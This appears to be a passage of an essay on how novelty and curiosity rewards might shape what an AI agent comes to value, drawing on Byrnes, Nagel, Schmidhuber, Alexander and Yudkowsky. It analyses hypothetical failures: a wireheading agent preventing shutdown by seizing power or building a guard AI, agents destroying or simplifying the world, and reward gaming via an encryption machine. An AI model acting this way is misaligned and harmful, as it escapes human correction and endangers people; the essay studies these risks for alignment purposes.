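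| What the agent learned first | Value of static | Value of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| New sight | 1 | 0 |
| Understanding gained | 0 | 1 |
| Unpredicted event | 1 | 0 |

The agent that learned all three together weights the concepts equally, but it prefers static to the proof by two to one because static combines two things it likes. The agent that learned "new sight" first and the one that learned "unpredicted event" first give the same answers here, and telling them apart would take something like the thousand identical rooms.

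Different training could have prevented the ambiguity. Eelen describes experiments in which a shock followed two cues presented together. When the animals also encountered one of the cues alone without a shock, the other became the stronger signal. If the training building had contained a screen of static that earned nothing, and the agent had started with all three concepts at zero, the only weights it could have learned that fit both the doors and the screen would be 1 for "understanding gained" and 0 for the others.

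A real value function is usually a network in which concepts overlap, so the fractions shouldn't be taken literally. The dependence on order is more general, so it matters which concept an agent learns first. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught has an immediate effect on how the other person behaves. By similar reasoning, understanding might well come last of the three. An agent needs only a memory of old sights to recognise a new one. It needs predictions to recognise an unpredicted event, and it needs to notice that its predictions have improved to recognise that it has understood something. But Byrnes also says the order in which desires form may depend on the training environment, or even on the random numbers used to set up the network.

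### Would the credit go to anything so abstract?

The example assumed that the agent credits general concepts, when it might just grow fond of particular rooms. Food can make an animal fond of one particular feeding place for life. There is an argument that novelty rewards are different:

1. A concept gains value when it is active and the reward is higher than expected, and loses value when the reward is lower than expected.
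2. A particular object stops earning novelty reward once it is familiar.
3. So particular objects lose their value, and a concept keeps its value only if it is active in many rewarded episodes and inactive in unrewarded ones.
4. The concepts that fit this description are abstract ones such as newness, understanding and surprise.
5. The agent has such concepts.

If all five premises are true, the agent ends up valuing something abstract. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it first sees each toy and nothing when it sees the toy again. On first sight, two concepts are active, "new" and the toy itself. With α at 0.25, the first toy gives each of them a weight of 0.25. Whenever the robot sees that toy again, only the toy's own concept is active, and its weight falls by a quarter. The weight of "new" rises with each new toy and reaches 0.94 after ten, while the tenth toy's own concept gains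 less than 0.02.

The first premise is a design choice in an artificial agent, but neuroscientists dispute whether it holds for brains. In the rat experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while the animals were learning which events follow which. The rats linked the cues before the stimulation to the events that came afterwards, but the cues didn't gain value. This looks more like an update to the world-model.

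Whether the second premise holds depends on the reward formula. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward from a screen of static, because static stays unpredictable, so "this screen" could keep its value indefinitely.

The third requires the agent to return to something it has already seen. A toy that the robot saw only once keeps whatever value it got, because the robot never saw it again and received less reward than it expected.

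The fourth premise seems the weakest, because places, tools and activities can also recur across rewarded episodes. Suppose an agent has a telescope that shows it something new every night. "Using the telescope" and "new" are both active each time, so they share the credit, or "using the telescope" gets all of it if the agent learned that first. The two would separate only if the agent also had nights when the telescope showed nothing new. With enough of those, the weight on "using the telescope" falls to 0 and the weight on "new" rises to 1. An agent that valued the telescope might build more telescopes and ignore an archive from which it could learn just as much.

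Animals can come to value acts and places. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, stimulating dopamine neurons teaches them to press levers, poke their noses into openings and prefer a place. This is weak evidence about novelty, because novelty fades as the animal gets used to the lever, while the experimenters' stimulation doesn't. A curious animal will eventually lose interest in a room full of toys, but it may keep valuing a tool for finding new things, such as a telescope or a search engine.

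The fifth premise is in tension with Byrnes's account. He thinks a learner needs a curiosity drive because it starts out knowing nothing, but credit can't go to a concept the learner doesn't have. An infant might enjoy a pattern when it meets one, but it can't want the pattern beforehand or plan to find it. As Byrnes warns in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), an innate drive is different from the learned concept we name it after, so the drive doesn't supply the missing concept either. A newborn's first credit would have to go to something cruder, such as movement.

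A crude first concept such as "movement" need not keep the credit. If a curtain moves every afternoon and the infant soon learns everything about it, an infant that credits "movement" will keep expecting rewards that don't come. These errors give a better concept, such as "new", a chance to take over. But they can't separate "new" from "understanding gained" or "unpredicted event" while those three always occur together. A concept that predicts the rewards well enough stays, even if the designer would have preferred another.

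A network trained on human writing may already have the relevant concepts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that evolution couldn't make people want genetic fitness because nobody had the concept until recently, whereas an AI may have concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in its training. It would presumably also have "understanding" and "discovery". All the candidates could then compete for credit from the first reward, as in the equal split, with the more noticeable ones at an advantage. Carlsmith adds that an AI can know what a concept means without being motivated by it.

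The argument shows that a novelty reward tends to weaken an agent's attachment to things that run out. It doesn't show that the agent then becomes attached to an abstract concept instead of a dependable tool, and it can't establish which concept that would be.

### Wanting the feeling of interest, or the reward itself

A fourth candidate is the reward itself, or the feeling that comes with it, which is present in every rewarded episode. People usually feel interest when they get curious about something. An artificial agent might have a sensor that reports its reward, or might work out that the reward exists. An agent could then come to want the feeling or the number instead of the discoveries that produce them.

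Wanting reward itself has an advantage in the long run because it fits every possible history of reward. The building example can show this with a fourth concept, "feeling of interest", which the agent has exactly when it gets a reward. If the agent learns all four concepts together from doors alone, each gets a weight of 1/4. If there is also static that earns nothing, "new sight" and "unpredicted event" drop to 0, and the other two rise to 1/2. If there are also cases in which the agent understands something but the reward function doesn't register it, "understanding gained" drops to 0 as well, and "feeling of interest" rises to 1.

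In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continued learning from reward tends to push an agent's desires in this direction. At the extreme, the agent seeks the reward signal by any available means. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which a wire stimulated an animal's brain directly. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites early studies by Olds and Milner in which rats stimulated their own brains by pressing a lever. In a later experiment by Olds, rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed.

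But wireheading isn't inevitable. To want reward, an agent needs a concept of it, and that concept has to get the credit. By the time the agent has the concept, other concepts may already predict the reward well enough to keep the new one from getting credit. The feeling of reward may also come slightly too late, after the event that caused it has got the credit. Byrnes thinks that almost everyone wants to feel good to some degree but that hardly anyone wants only that. He guesses that a mathematician would turn down both a pill that gave a false memory of proving a great theorem and one that gave only the pleasure of proving it.

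Knowing about a reward isn't enough to make an agent want it, either. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would give him intense feelings, he is more or less indifferent when he imagines it. People get addicted by taking cocaine, not by reading about it. Similarly, an agent could know where the computer stores its reward and have no wish to change the number. But if it changed the number once, the next update would give that act a very high value, and the agent would want to do it again. An agent that foresaw this might avoid trying, as some people avoid their first cigarette.

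A designer could also leave the reward number out of the agent's observations, but that would help only until the agent worked out that the number existed or read its own code. Byrnes suggests finding the agent's concept of reward and disconnecting it from the value function, but he has only a vague idea of how to do this.

An agent that wanted the feeling of interest would act differently depending on the formula behind the feeling. Under a reward for surprise, it could watch static. Under a count bonus, it could erase its list of rooms and enjoy opening all the doors again. Under compression progress, it could forget the rule behind the AAAB pattern, keep the hundred pictures, and collect another 80 bits by rediscovering the rule. An agent that valued understanding would have a reason not to do this, because it would lose what it knew. An agent that wanted only the reward number would not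 need the doors or the pictures if it could write a larger number into memory.

Byrnes argues that such an agent could do harm before it ends up like someone lost in a drug high. While the agent is still planning, it can foresee that people will notice, switch it off and repair the fault. A better plan would stop them. The agent might take control of its surroundings or the power supply, or build a second AI to guard it while it enjoys the reward.

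That conclusion depends on how far into the future the agent cares about reward. *The technical alignment problem* traces this kind of power-seeking to preferences about the future, especially the distant future. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible over many years would have a strong reason to protect its supply of reward. If it cared only about the next second, it would take the reward and do nothing to stop people from switching it off later.

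## An agent that values understanding

Suppose the agent in the building has come to value understanding. In the second building it walks past the screen of static, leaves the thousand identical rooms shut, and spends the afternoon working out the lifts from its old observations. It wants an accurate and general model of how things work. An accurate model makes correct predictions, and a general one covers many cases with a few principles, including cases the agent has never met. A complete log of last month's lift journeys would be accurate, but the agent couldn't use it to predict tomorrow's journeys unless it found the rule behind them.

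The agent wants to be in that state, and learning matters to it only as the way there. (An agent that valued the moment of learning would be closer to valuing discovery.)

Some agents that wanted something similar to understanding would have earned the same reward in training. An agent that wanted information would value the log as much as the rule, and a longer log even more. One that wanted true beliefs could get them by memorising the serial number of every light bulb. One that only wanted to know what was behind a particular door would lose interest once it had looked.

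### What curiosity aims at

People who study natural curiosity disagree about which of these it seeks. In *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), the philosopher Jennifer Nagel notes that some say it aims at knowledge, some say information, and several say both. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne held in the 1960s that animals seek only stimulation that carries information, while people also seek knowledge.

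In *Natural curiosity* (2023), Nagel argues that curiosity aims at gaining knowledge in animals as well as people. If it were an appetite for raw information, a screen of static ought to be fascinating, because nobody can shorten the description of what it shows. Nagel thinks static bores us because we have no particular expectations for it to violate. (This is surprise in the everyday sense. By the formula −log₂ p, every frame of static is enormously surprising.)

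The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that even bees are curious, but that they can't want knowledge because they have no concept of it. On his account, a lost bee has a question about the world (where is the hive?) but no thoughts about its own mind. He later added to this account internal signals that mean roughly "not known" and "learning is happening", so that finding out can feel rewarding. He also writes that an animal satisfies its curiosity by gaining a belief that answers the question.

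Nagel objects that if curiosity only served to end hesitation, a false belief would do just as well. Carruthers describes a cat that can't tell whether a new mechanical toy is a mouse, a ball or something unknown. The cat could end its hesitation by wrongly deciding that the toy was a mouse, but evolution would be unlikely to favour that.

The objection seems right about what curiosity is for, but an animal might still not want knowledge. Nagel's own comparison with thirst shows why. The brain detects thirst from the concentration of ions around certain neurons, and thirst exists to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. A thirsty animal presumably wants water, not a particular ion concentration or fluid balance. Likewise, Nagel says that the brain detects surprise and that curiosity exists to increase knowledge, but the curious animal may just want to see what is under the log.

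Nagel suggests how a reward for surprise could lead an agent to seek understanding. A reinforcement learner can give up a small reward now for larger ones later, and a theory that covers many cases gives more chances of a surprising counterexample than a single fact does. A reward for surprise should therefore strengthen whatever led the agent to form such theories. But the agent would then value theories only as a means to surprise. If it found an easier source of surprises, it would have no reason to keep theorising, and Nagel grants that artificial agents of this kind can get stuck on things like repeated coin flips.

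### Curiosity about a single question

Much everyday curiosity is narrower than a desire to understand things. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) surveys research on "specific curiosity", the desire to know one particular thing. In the paper's example, a reader of a detective story sees a dark splash on a white-papered wall and wonders how it got there. The reader can want an explanation they don't yet have because the question is made of familiar concepts such as walls and fluids. A page later, the reader learns that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, and that curiosity ends. The reader has no wish to reread the page about the soup, whereas a rat will press the same lever for food again and again.

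Ady and colleagues found few experiments that test whether curiosity stops when people get their answer. In one, Wiggin and colleagues showed everybody a blurred picture and then showed only some of them the sharp version. Those who hadn't seen the sharp version reported stronger curiosity. Fastrich and Murayama found that people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had received the first answer. Ady and colleagues interpret this as a new curiosity about a new object, made more likely by a lingering readiness to be curious.

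An agent with only specific curiosity could easily be mistaken for one that values understanding, because answers tend to raise new questions. Ady and colleagues built a simple agent that moved around a grid where certain places made it curious. Over time it learned to seek out those places, so it had come to value a source of questions.

An agent that valued understanding would object to having its memory of old answers wiped, because it would lose part of what it wanted. Specific curiosity gives an agent no reason to object, because it has already answered those questions.

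### What animals and people give up to find out

Animals and people want information that is of no use to them. Nagel describes an experiment by Hsee and Ruan in which people spent four minutes in a room with some trick pens while supposedly waiting for another study to start. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a painful shock when clicked, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers were a mixture of the two kinds. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones.

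This is good evidence that people wanted information, though they may have clicked partly because they like chance itself. It is poor evidence that they wanted to understand, because the research assistant had already explained the stickers and a click only revealed which kind of pen this one was. Nagel points out that people do learn something lasting from the click, since they can now classify the pen. But this is only one fact about a single pen.

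Wang and Hayden found that rhesus monkeys would give up juice for information they could not use about the outcomes of gambles. The amount of juice they gave up was proportional to the amount of information. A fifty-fifty gamble has 1 bit of uncertainty and a nine-to-one gamble has about 0.47 bits, so a monkey should give up about twice as much juice to learn the result of the fifty-fifty gamble. This is strong evidence that the monkeys wanted information, though the result of a gamble teaches a monkey nothing general about gambles it already knows, and the monkey may also have wanted an end to the suspense.

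Some experiments come closer to showing that an agent values understanding. Lau and colleagues offered people the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick if they would risk an electric shock. The more curious people were, the greater the risk they accepted. The secret of a trick is an explanation, but people took the same kind of gamble for trivia, so they may not have valued explanations in particular. Harlow gave monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that they had to work in the right order. Although the monkeys could see that it held no food, they kept at it until they could solve it accurately, and they learned much as hungry animals learn for food. A monkey that only wanted to know whether the puzzle would open could have stopped after the first success, so these monkeys seem to have wanted some sort of mastery, or else they enjoyed moving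 the parts.

Curiosity is also often strongest at moderate uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found that most people were most curious about trivia questions when they were roughly half sure of the answer. That could mean that people prefer material they can learn from. It could equally mean that they want information, because learning whether a guess is right provides the most information when the odds are even. A study of infants by Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin better distinguishes these explanations. The infants looked away from events that were too predictable or too unpredictable. If they had wanted raw information, they would have kept watching the unpredictable ones.

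Exploration produces understanding, but the agent needn't want to understand. Renner compared rats from bare cages with rats that had grown up among wooden toys and tunnels. All of them explored a new arena, and then a noisy remote-controlled car chased them there. Only the rats from the furnished cages found their way out through a cardboard ramp within three minutes. They had learned something about objects that carried over to a new problem, whether or not they had wanted to. Nagel notes that AlphaZero, a program whose reward depended only on the results of its games, gained superhuman knowledge of chess in the process.

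In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) include the intrinsic value of understanding among human goals, and note that children test hypotheses as a form of play. A creature that valued understanding would do this, but so would one that valued information gain. An experiment could better distinguish the two by letting people choose between the answers to ten puzzles and a method for solving all puzzles of that kind, when neither would be useful afterwards. There is strong evidence that people and monkeys want information for its own sake, but only suggestive evidence that they want understanding.

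### Understanding of what?

The agent in the building could have come to value understanding floor plans, understanding buildings or understanding in general, since all three fit its training record. If it valued understanding floor plans, it might spend all its time in architects' archives. If it valued understanding in general, it would still have to choose a subject, and even a level of description. Lange and Kording contrast two accounts of a broken vase. In one, the energy of the fall becomes stress that spreads cracks through countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. An agent that wanted to understand the vase might want either account, or both.

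Carruthers and Nagel disagree about what makes people curious. Carruthers says that something unknown makes us curious only if it bears on our goals or existing interests, as when a wildlife enthusiast sees a movement in a tree. Nagel asks whether someone who clicks yellow pens out of curiosity must then be a pen enthusiast, and suggests that we may be attracted to learning problems of manageable difficulty on any subject. If Carruthers is right about an artificial agent, what it is curious about will depend on its other values. If Nagel is right, it will be curious about whatever offers a learning problem of manageable difficulty, which might not be anything in the physical world.

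### Rule 110 and the digits of π

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes imagines a curious AGI that spends eternity running Rule 110 in its head, finding deeper and deeper patterns and ignoring the universe. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and all update together. A cell that is on turns off if both its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on. Otherwise it stays the same. Despite the simplicity of this rule, some starting rows grow into tangles of moving and colliding shapes. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no single method can answer every question about what a row will eventually do. Rule 110 also takes little compute to run and has no noise, and the agent can observe all of it.

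For Rule 110 to absorb the agent, three things have to be true:

- **No preferred subject.** A pattern in Rule 110 counts for as much as an equally deep pattern in biology.
- **No saturation.** The agent always has more to find, and never cares so little about the next pattern that it stops.
- **No competing value.** The agent doesn't want food, company or the completion of its assigned task enough to break off.

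A designer could address the first of these by building in a pull towards certain subjects, as Byrnes suggests. He cites evidence that the human brainstem forces a newborn's attention onto faces, and thinks an AGI might need such a pull only early in training.

Saturation depends on what the agent counts as understanding. If knowing the rule is enough, the agent is finished within seconds, and it has more to learn only if it also wants to know the rule's consequences. Under Schmidhuber's compression reward, an agent that has found the rule can earn little more reward by shortening its description, because the rule is already about as short as a description can be. Under the variant that counts running time, the agent can keep earning reward by finding quicker ways to predict the cells.

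Byrnes's AGI that covers the Earth with computers to calculate digits of π raises the same question. A short program generates all the digits, so an agent content with the rule would stop there. Suppose it wants to know something harder, such as whether all ten digits turn up equally often in the long run. A proof could settle that, perhaps with very little computing, but calculating more digits couldn't, because any finite stretch might be unrepresentative. So Byrnes's agent seems to value digits, or patterns in digits, rather than an understanding of them.

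That is only partly reassuring, because computers also help find proofs. The π example depends on the same three premises as the Rule 110 example, and also on the premise that more computing keeps bringing more understanding. The agent has to care about what it will understand years from now for building the computers to be worthwhile, and it has to be capable of taking the land and power. An agent absorbed in Rule 110 might start out harmless and later want more memory for longer rows.

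A little algebra shows how much work the last premise on the list does. Suppose n computers bring the agent ln n units of understanding, so that each new computer adds less than the one before. Suppose also that it has some other value, such as concern for the people it would displace, which makes each computer cost it c:

value = ln n − cn

The value is highest at n = 1/c. With c at 0.001, the agent stops at a thousand computers. If c is zero, it keeps adding computers, however small the gain from the next one. Even a weak competing value therefore sets a limit when returns diminish, though it would make no difference if they didn't. That limit may still be far too high for the people living there.

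### Whether it could ever be satisfied

Moreno-Bote and colleagues distinguish goals and drives, which end when an animal has met them, from an overall objective that persists. Finding a well ends the search for water, but on their view the animal stays motivated to move and explore. Specific curiosity ends like a goal. A desire to understand a whole topic could end too. Ady and colleagues mention a state that psychologists call knowledge satiation, in which people feel that they completely understand a topic, and an agent that wanted to understand the lifts could reach that state.

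An agent that wanted to understand everything would fail, because Rule 110 alone can supply more questions than it could answer. It might have a standard of "good enough", as people seem to. Lange and Kording point out that people manage with rough models of a very complicated world. But reaching that standard wouldn't make the agent idle. Because it values being in a state of understanding, it has a reason to stay in that state, and so to protect its memory and copy what it knows. It would also have a reason to dislike changes that made its model out of date.

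The agent might improve the match between its model and the world by changing the world. If it can't work out how the lifts move, it could jam them on the ground floor and then predict them perfectly. The rewards for learning progress and compression progress don't favour this for long, because the agent soon has nothing left to learn from a jammed lift. But an agent that had come to value accurate predictions, rather than improvement in them, would be content to leave the lifts jammed.

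Some formal theories of behaviour give agents a preference for predictability. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe the free energy principle, in which agents act to keep their observations unsurprising, and a version of "empowerment" in which agents value predictable changes more than unpredictable ones.

Whether the agent simplifies the world depends on how its value function measures understanding. If the world contains 100 systems that each work on a different principle, and the agent understands 60 of them, it could study ten more, destroy the 40 it doesn't understand, or build 900 clocks of a kind it already understands.

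| Action | Share of systems understood | Number of systems understood | Principles understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Study ten more | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Destroy the other 40 | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| Build 900 clocks | 96% | 960 | 60 |

An agent that values the share of things it understands destroys the things it doesn't understand. One that values the number of things it understands fills the world with things that are easy to understand, such as clocks. Only an agent that values understanding principles goes on studying. If studying was the only option in training, all three measures rose together, so the rewards couldn't have distinguished between them.

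Destruction also looks less attractive if understanding includes knowledge of the past. An agent that burns a library can easily know what the library contains now, but it has made it harder to find out what the library contained before.

### Would a curious AI keep humans alive?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he vowed that it would seek to "understand the universe", McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. Musk also presented this as a safety plan. He argued that an AI that was as curious as possible would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and partly because he feared that an AI taught to be good might become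 the opposite.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in happy people. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

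An agent interested in people also doesn't need to keep many of them alive. Alexander suggests that the AI might dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and from then on run simulations that need few resources. It might decide that intelligent lizards would be more interesting. Or it might find that the most complex thing about us is how fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

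He also doubts that anybody could train the intended kind of curiosity. An AI might pass every test by uncovering lost Maya cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. This is the "share" column of the table on a larger scale. He argues that an AI that followed orders would be safer, because Musk could order it to be curious and then order it to stop. Curiosity could also flip, into a preference for moon rocks over cities.

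Musk's argument is stronger if the agent values humanity as evidence rather than because it finds people interesting. Humanity is the only known technological civilisation, and an agent that destroyed it could never find out what it would have done next. A simulation built from a theory of people would inherit the theory's mistakes, so the agent would need real people to check it against. Unlike contented rats, people also keep inventing things. The agent would give up little by leaving them alone, since the Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass.

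This gives an agent that values understanding a reason not to destroy humanity early or carelessly. It is a much weaker reason to let eight billion people live as they like. A reserve with a small fraction of them might preserve most of the evidence, and the agent could learn a lot from experiments that nobody would volunteer for. The reason also weakens as the agent's predictions improve, or if it can scan people in enough detail to simulate them without a theory. Alexander has no objection to an AI that wants to understand the universe, so long as it has other goals. If one of those goals is concern for people, though, that concern would protect them more than the desire to understand would.

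## An agent that values discovery

"Discovery" can mean just seeing something new, and an agent that valued that would open all thousand identical rooms in the second building. A more discerning agent might value the event of coming to understand something. It would behave just like an agent that values understanding until it had worked out the lifts. It would then have had the event it valued and would have little further interest in the lifts, whereas an agent that values understanding would want to keep what it had learned.

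### The same knowledge, learned fast or slowly

Suppose the building contains 100 mechanisms that each work on a different principle. One agent learns all 100 principles from the engineers' manual on its first morning. Another works them out for itself, one a day. After 100 days they know the same things.

Suppose an agent can learn 100 principles on the first day by reading a manual, or work out one a day for 100 days without it. An agent that values being in a state of understanding would read the manual, because the number of principles it knows each day, added up over the 100 days, would be 10,000 instead of 5,050. An agent that values discovery might count the days on which it discovers something. It would then leave the manual shut, since reading it gives one such day instead of 100. But it might instead add up how much it learns, and then the two options tie at 100 principles.

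There is some reason to expect the agent to credit a novelty reward to the event of working something out rather than the state of understanding it. The agent still understands the ground floor while it walks back to the stairs, but it earns no reward on the way. The concept "just worked something out" is active only when the reward comes. If both concepts start with a weight of 0, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the event a final weight of 1 and the state a final weight of 0.

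Ordinary value estimates also suggest that the agent will value discovery. With γ at 1, the future reward is 10 in a building with ten things left to learn and 0 in a building that the agent understands completely. So an accurate value function assigns a higher value to the building where the agent can still learn something. This isn't conclusive, because a planning agent may learn to judge plans by how they end, and every plan that earned reward in training ended with the agent knowing more than before.

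### Ignorance as a resource

An agent that values discovery needs things it doesn't know but could learn, and each discovery uses one up. It could make the supply last by learning only one mechanism a day. It could have somebody hide the manual, or forget what it has learned and learn it again. It could also create new things to learn. People do all of this on a small scale when they avoid spoilers, wrap presents, set crosswords and reread detective stories after forgetting who did it.

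The compression-progress formula rewards some of these strategies and not others. For an agent that starts with an empty history, the rewards add up to

total reward = bits the observations cost on arrival − bits the whole history costs at the end

The hundred pictures from the pattern screen took 100 bits to encode on arrival and 20 at the end. The difference is the 80 bits calculated earlier. The agent therefore gets the most reward from observations that look complicated when they arrive and later turn out to be simple.

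Rationing delays the reward but doesn't change the total. If later rewards count for less, rationing makes the agent worse off. With a discount of 1 per cent a day, working out one mechanism a day is worth about 63 per cent as much as learning all 100 on the first day. Hiding the manual before reading it has the same effect. Hiding it afterwards achieves nothing, because the manual's contents are already part of the agent's history.

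Forgetting a rule increases the agent's total reward only if the agent avoids the penalty for forgetting. When it forgets the AAAB rule, its description of the hundred pictures grows by 80 bits. Under the plain formula, it loses 80 bits of reward, which it regains when it rediscovers the rule. The agent would gain overall if the designer had set all negative rewards to zero. It would also gain if it deleted the pictures first, leaving no history to compare, then forgot the rule and watched the screen again. Schmidhuber's first principle in *Driven by Compression Progress* is to keep all data, which would prevent the second method as long as the agent can't alter the stored data.

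Manufacturing things to learn earns the full reward, because nothing in the formula depends on where an observation came from.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks that people are already motivated by something like this reward. In his terms, a discovery is an unusually large compression breakthrough. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that compresses the record of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity compresses it further by accounting for deviations that Newton's law left unexplained.

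On this theory, the more briefly an observer can describe something using what they already know, the more beautiful they find it. Someone who has seen many faces needs only a few extra bits to encode a new face close to their average, so they find it beautiful. Interest is the rate at which the description gets shorter, so a beautiful thing becomes boring once the observer has no more to find in it. Artists and comedians combine familiar things in ways that reveal a regularity the audience had not noticed, which makes the whole shorter to describe than the separate parts. Schmidhuber gives his own experience of learning to juggle three balls after the age of 25 as an example. He practised in front of a mirror and saw an idiotic grin on his face whenever he made progress.

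The theory explains well why a song is dull after ten plays in a row and why music in a wholly unfamiliar style can sound like noise. It explains less well why people love some songs for decades. Schmidhuber attributes some of this to other rewards, such as the memory of a first kiss, but the theory is hard to refute if exceptions can be explained this way. His evidence in 2008 was mostly anecdotal. He proposed an experiment in which people would learn to predict sequences and report how rewarding it felt, to test whether the feeling peaked when their predictions were improving fastest.

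In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his agents for prediction error, optimistically assuming that a large error would shrink with learning. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement, so that noise would earn nothing, and in 1995 to rewarding information gain. In a 1997 version, two programs designed experiments and bet against each other on the results. Each earned reward by finding regularities that the other hadn't learned, so they were already creating things for each other to learn.

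### A machine that encrypts zeros

According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, that gain in compression was the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected during the questions. In a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he recalled arguing that science does help to compress observations, but that a machine that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key would raise the AI's score far more.

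Suppose the machine encrypts a billion zeros with a random 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, so the agent needs about a billion bits to describe what it saw. Then the machine reveals the key. The agent can now describe the same stream as a billion zeros encrypted with this key, which takes 256 bits for the key, about 30 for the number of zeros and a short program for the cipher. The agent has saved almost a billion bits, about 12 million times what it earned for the AAAB rule.

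The machine then picks another key and starts again. An ordinary computer can encrypt a billion bits in about a second, and there are 2^256 possible keys, so the agent will never run out of keys.

The agent earns the same reward even if it knows all along that the message is all zeros, because the formula counts the bits needed to reproduce what the agent saw, which was the encrypted stream. Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that an attacker may already know some of the messages, and a good cipher still stops the attacker from predicting the next encrypted bit. The agent could even build the machine itself and still earn the reward, as long as it didn't know the key. Old keys don't help it predict new ones, so it earns as much in the hundredth round as in the first.

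The agent's senses and reward function are working as designed here, and its description of the past really does get shorter, so this isn't wireheading, which is a problem for any reward. The formula rewards some real discoveries in the same way. A million digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to store if the agent sees no pattern in them, and very few once it has found a program that generates them.

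Requiring the agent to make the discovery by its own efforts would not help either. The machine could leave only 30 bits of the key unknown, and the agent would find them by trying up to about a billion keys.

### A compressor with unlimited time

The agent earns the billion-bit reward only if it cannot break the cipher. A compressor with unlimited computing time would try every key until one reproduced the start of the stream. It would then have a short description of the stream before the machine revealed the key, so learning the key from the machine would save it almost no bits.

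Looks (2010) works through a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. A program expands a random seed of n bits into 2^n bits that look random, and the agent then sees the seed. If only the length of the description counts, the seed saves nothing, because the agent could already describe the sequence by storing its first few bits and an instruction to search for the seed that produces them. If each doubling of running time also counts as one bit, the seed saves at most about log n bits, because writing out 2^n bits takes almost as long as trying 2^n seeds.

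For the billion zeros, writing out the bits takes about 2^30 steps and trying all the keys takes at least 2^256, so under this second measure the key saves somewhat over 200 bits. That is more than the AAAB rule saved but far less than a billion.

As Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the reward for agents with limited computing power. No physical computer could try 2^256 keys, so the objection applies to every agent anyone might build.

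### Looks's two caveats

Looks concludes that people can't be rewarding themselves for compression progress alone, and suggests they weight it by how much the data matter to them. Progress on faces, relationships or the contents of books would count, but progress on a pseudorandom sequence wouldn't. Looks admits this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical.

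Weights seem a weak repair for an artificial agent, because the designer has to supply them and a modified machine could get round them. The machine could draw a million faces and let a secret key choose the features. The agent would be looking at faces, which have a high weight, and the key would still shorten their description. Arbital warns more generally that when a designer penalises one unwanted option, the agent's next best option is often a similar one that just escapes the penalty.

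The other caveat is that people and many animals may not discount future rewards the way the temporal-difference update does. The update multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, but Looks cites evidence that they multiply it by roughly 1/(1 + t). This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it makes them change their minds as a reward gets closer. For example, someone choosing between 10 units of insight today and 15 tomorrow values tomorrow's 15 at only 7.5, so they take the 10. If the same choice is ten days off, the 10 units are worth 0.91 and the 15 are worth 1.25, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when the day comes, they take the 10.

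Someone who plans to wait but gives in to temptation will spoil their own discoveries by skipping to the end. Looks suggests that people therefore get most from experiences that set the pace for them, even when they could in theory have got more by pacing themselves. A film in a cinema does this better than a detective novel, whose reader can turn to the last page at any time. Looks reports no test of this idea, but it explains why an agent might want somebody to hide the manual. An agent that expects to give in to temptation has a reason to put the answers out of reach. An agent that discounts by γ^t has no such reason, because it will stick to a plan to wait.

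### Later versions of the theory

*Coherence Progress*, a paper by Schaul, Pape, Schmidhuber and colleagues, splits compression progress into two parts. Coherence progress is, roughly, how much a new observation adds to compression by fitting with older ones, while the compressor stays the same. Learning progress comes from improving the compressor on observations it already has, which the paper compares to thinking through past experience. The researchers tested coherence progress on Wikipedia articles about animals. Starting from the article on humans, a program that always chose the article with the most coherence progress went on to chimpanzees, hippopotamuses, jaguars and leopards. It never picked an empty or scrambled article.

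This split suggests another reply to the encryption objection. Once the agent knows how to use a key, each new key is just another observation and brings only the first kind of progress. If the designer rewarded only learning progress, the machine would stop yielding reward after the first round, unless someone kept inventing new ciphers. But the agent would also get no reward for finding evidence that makes sense of older evidence, as the Rosetta Stone did for Egyptian inscriptions.

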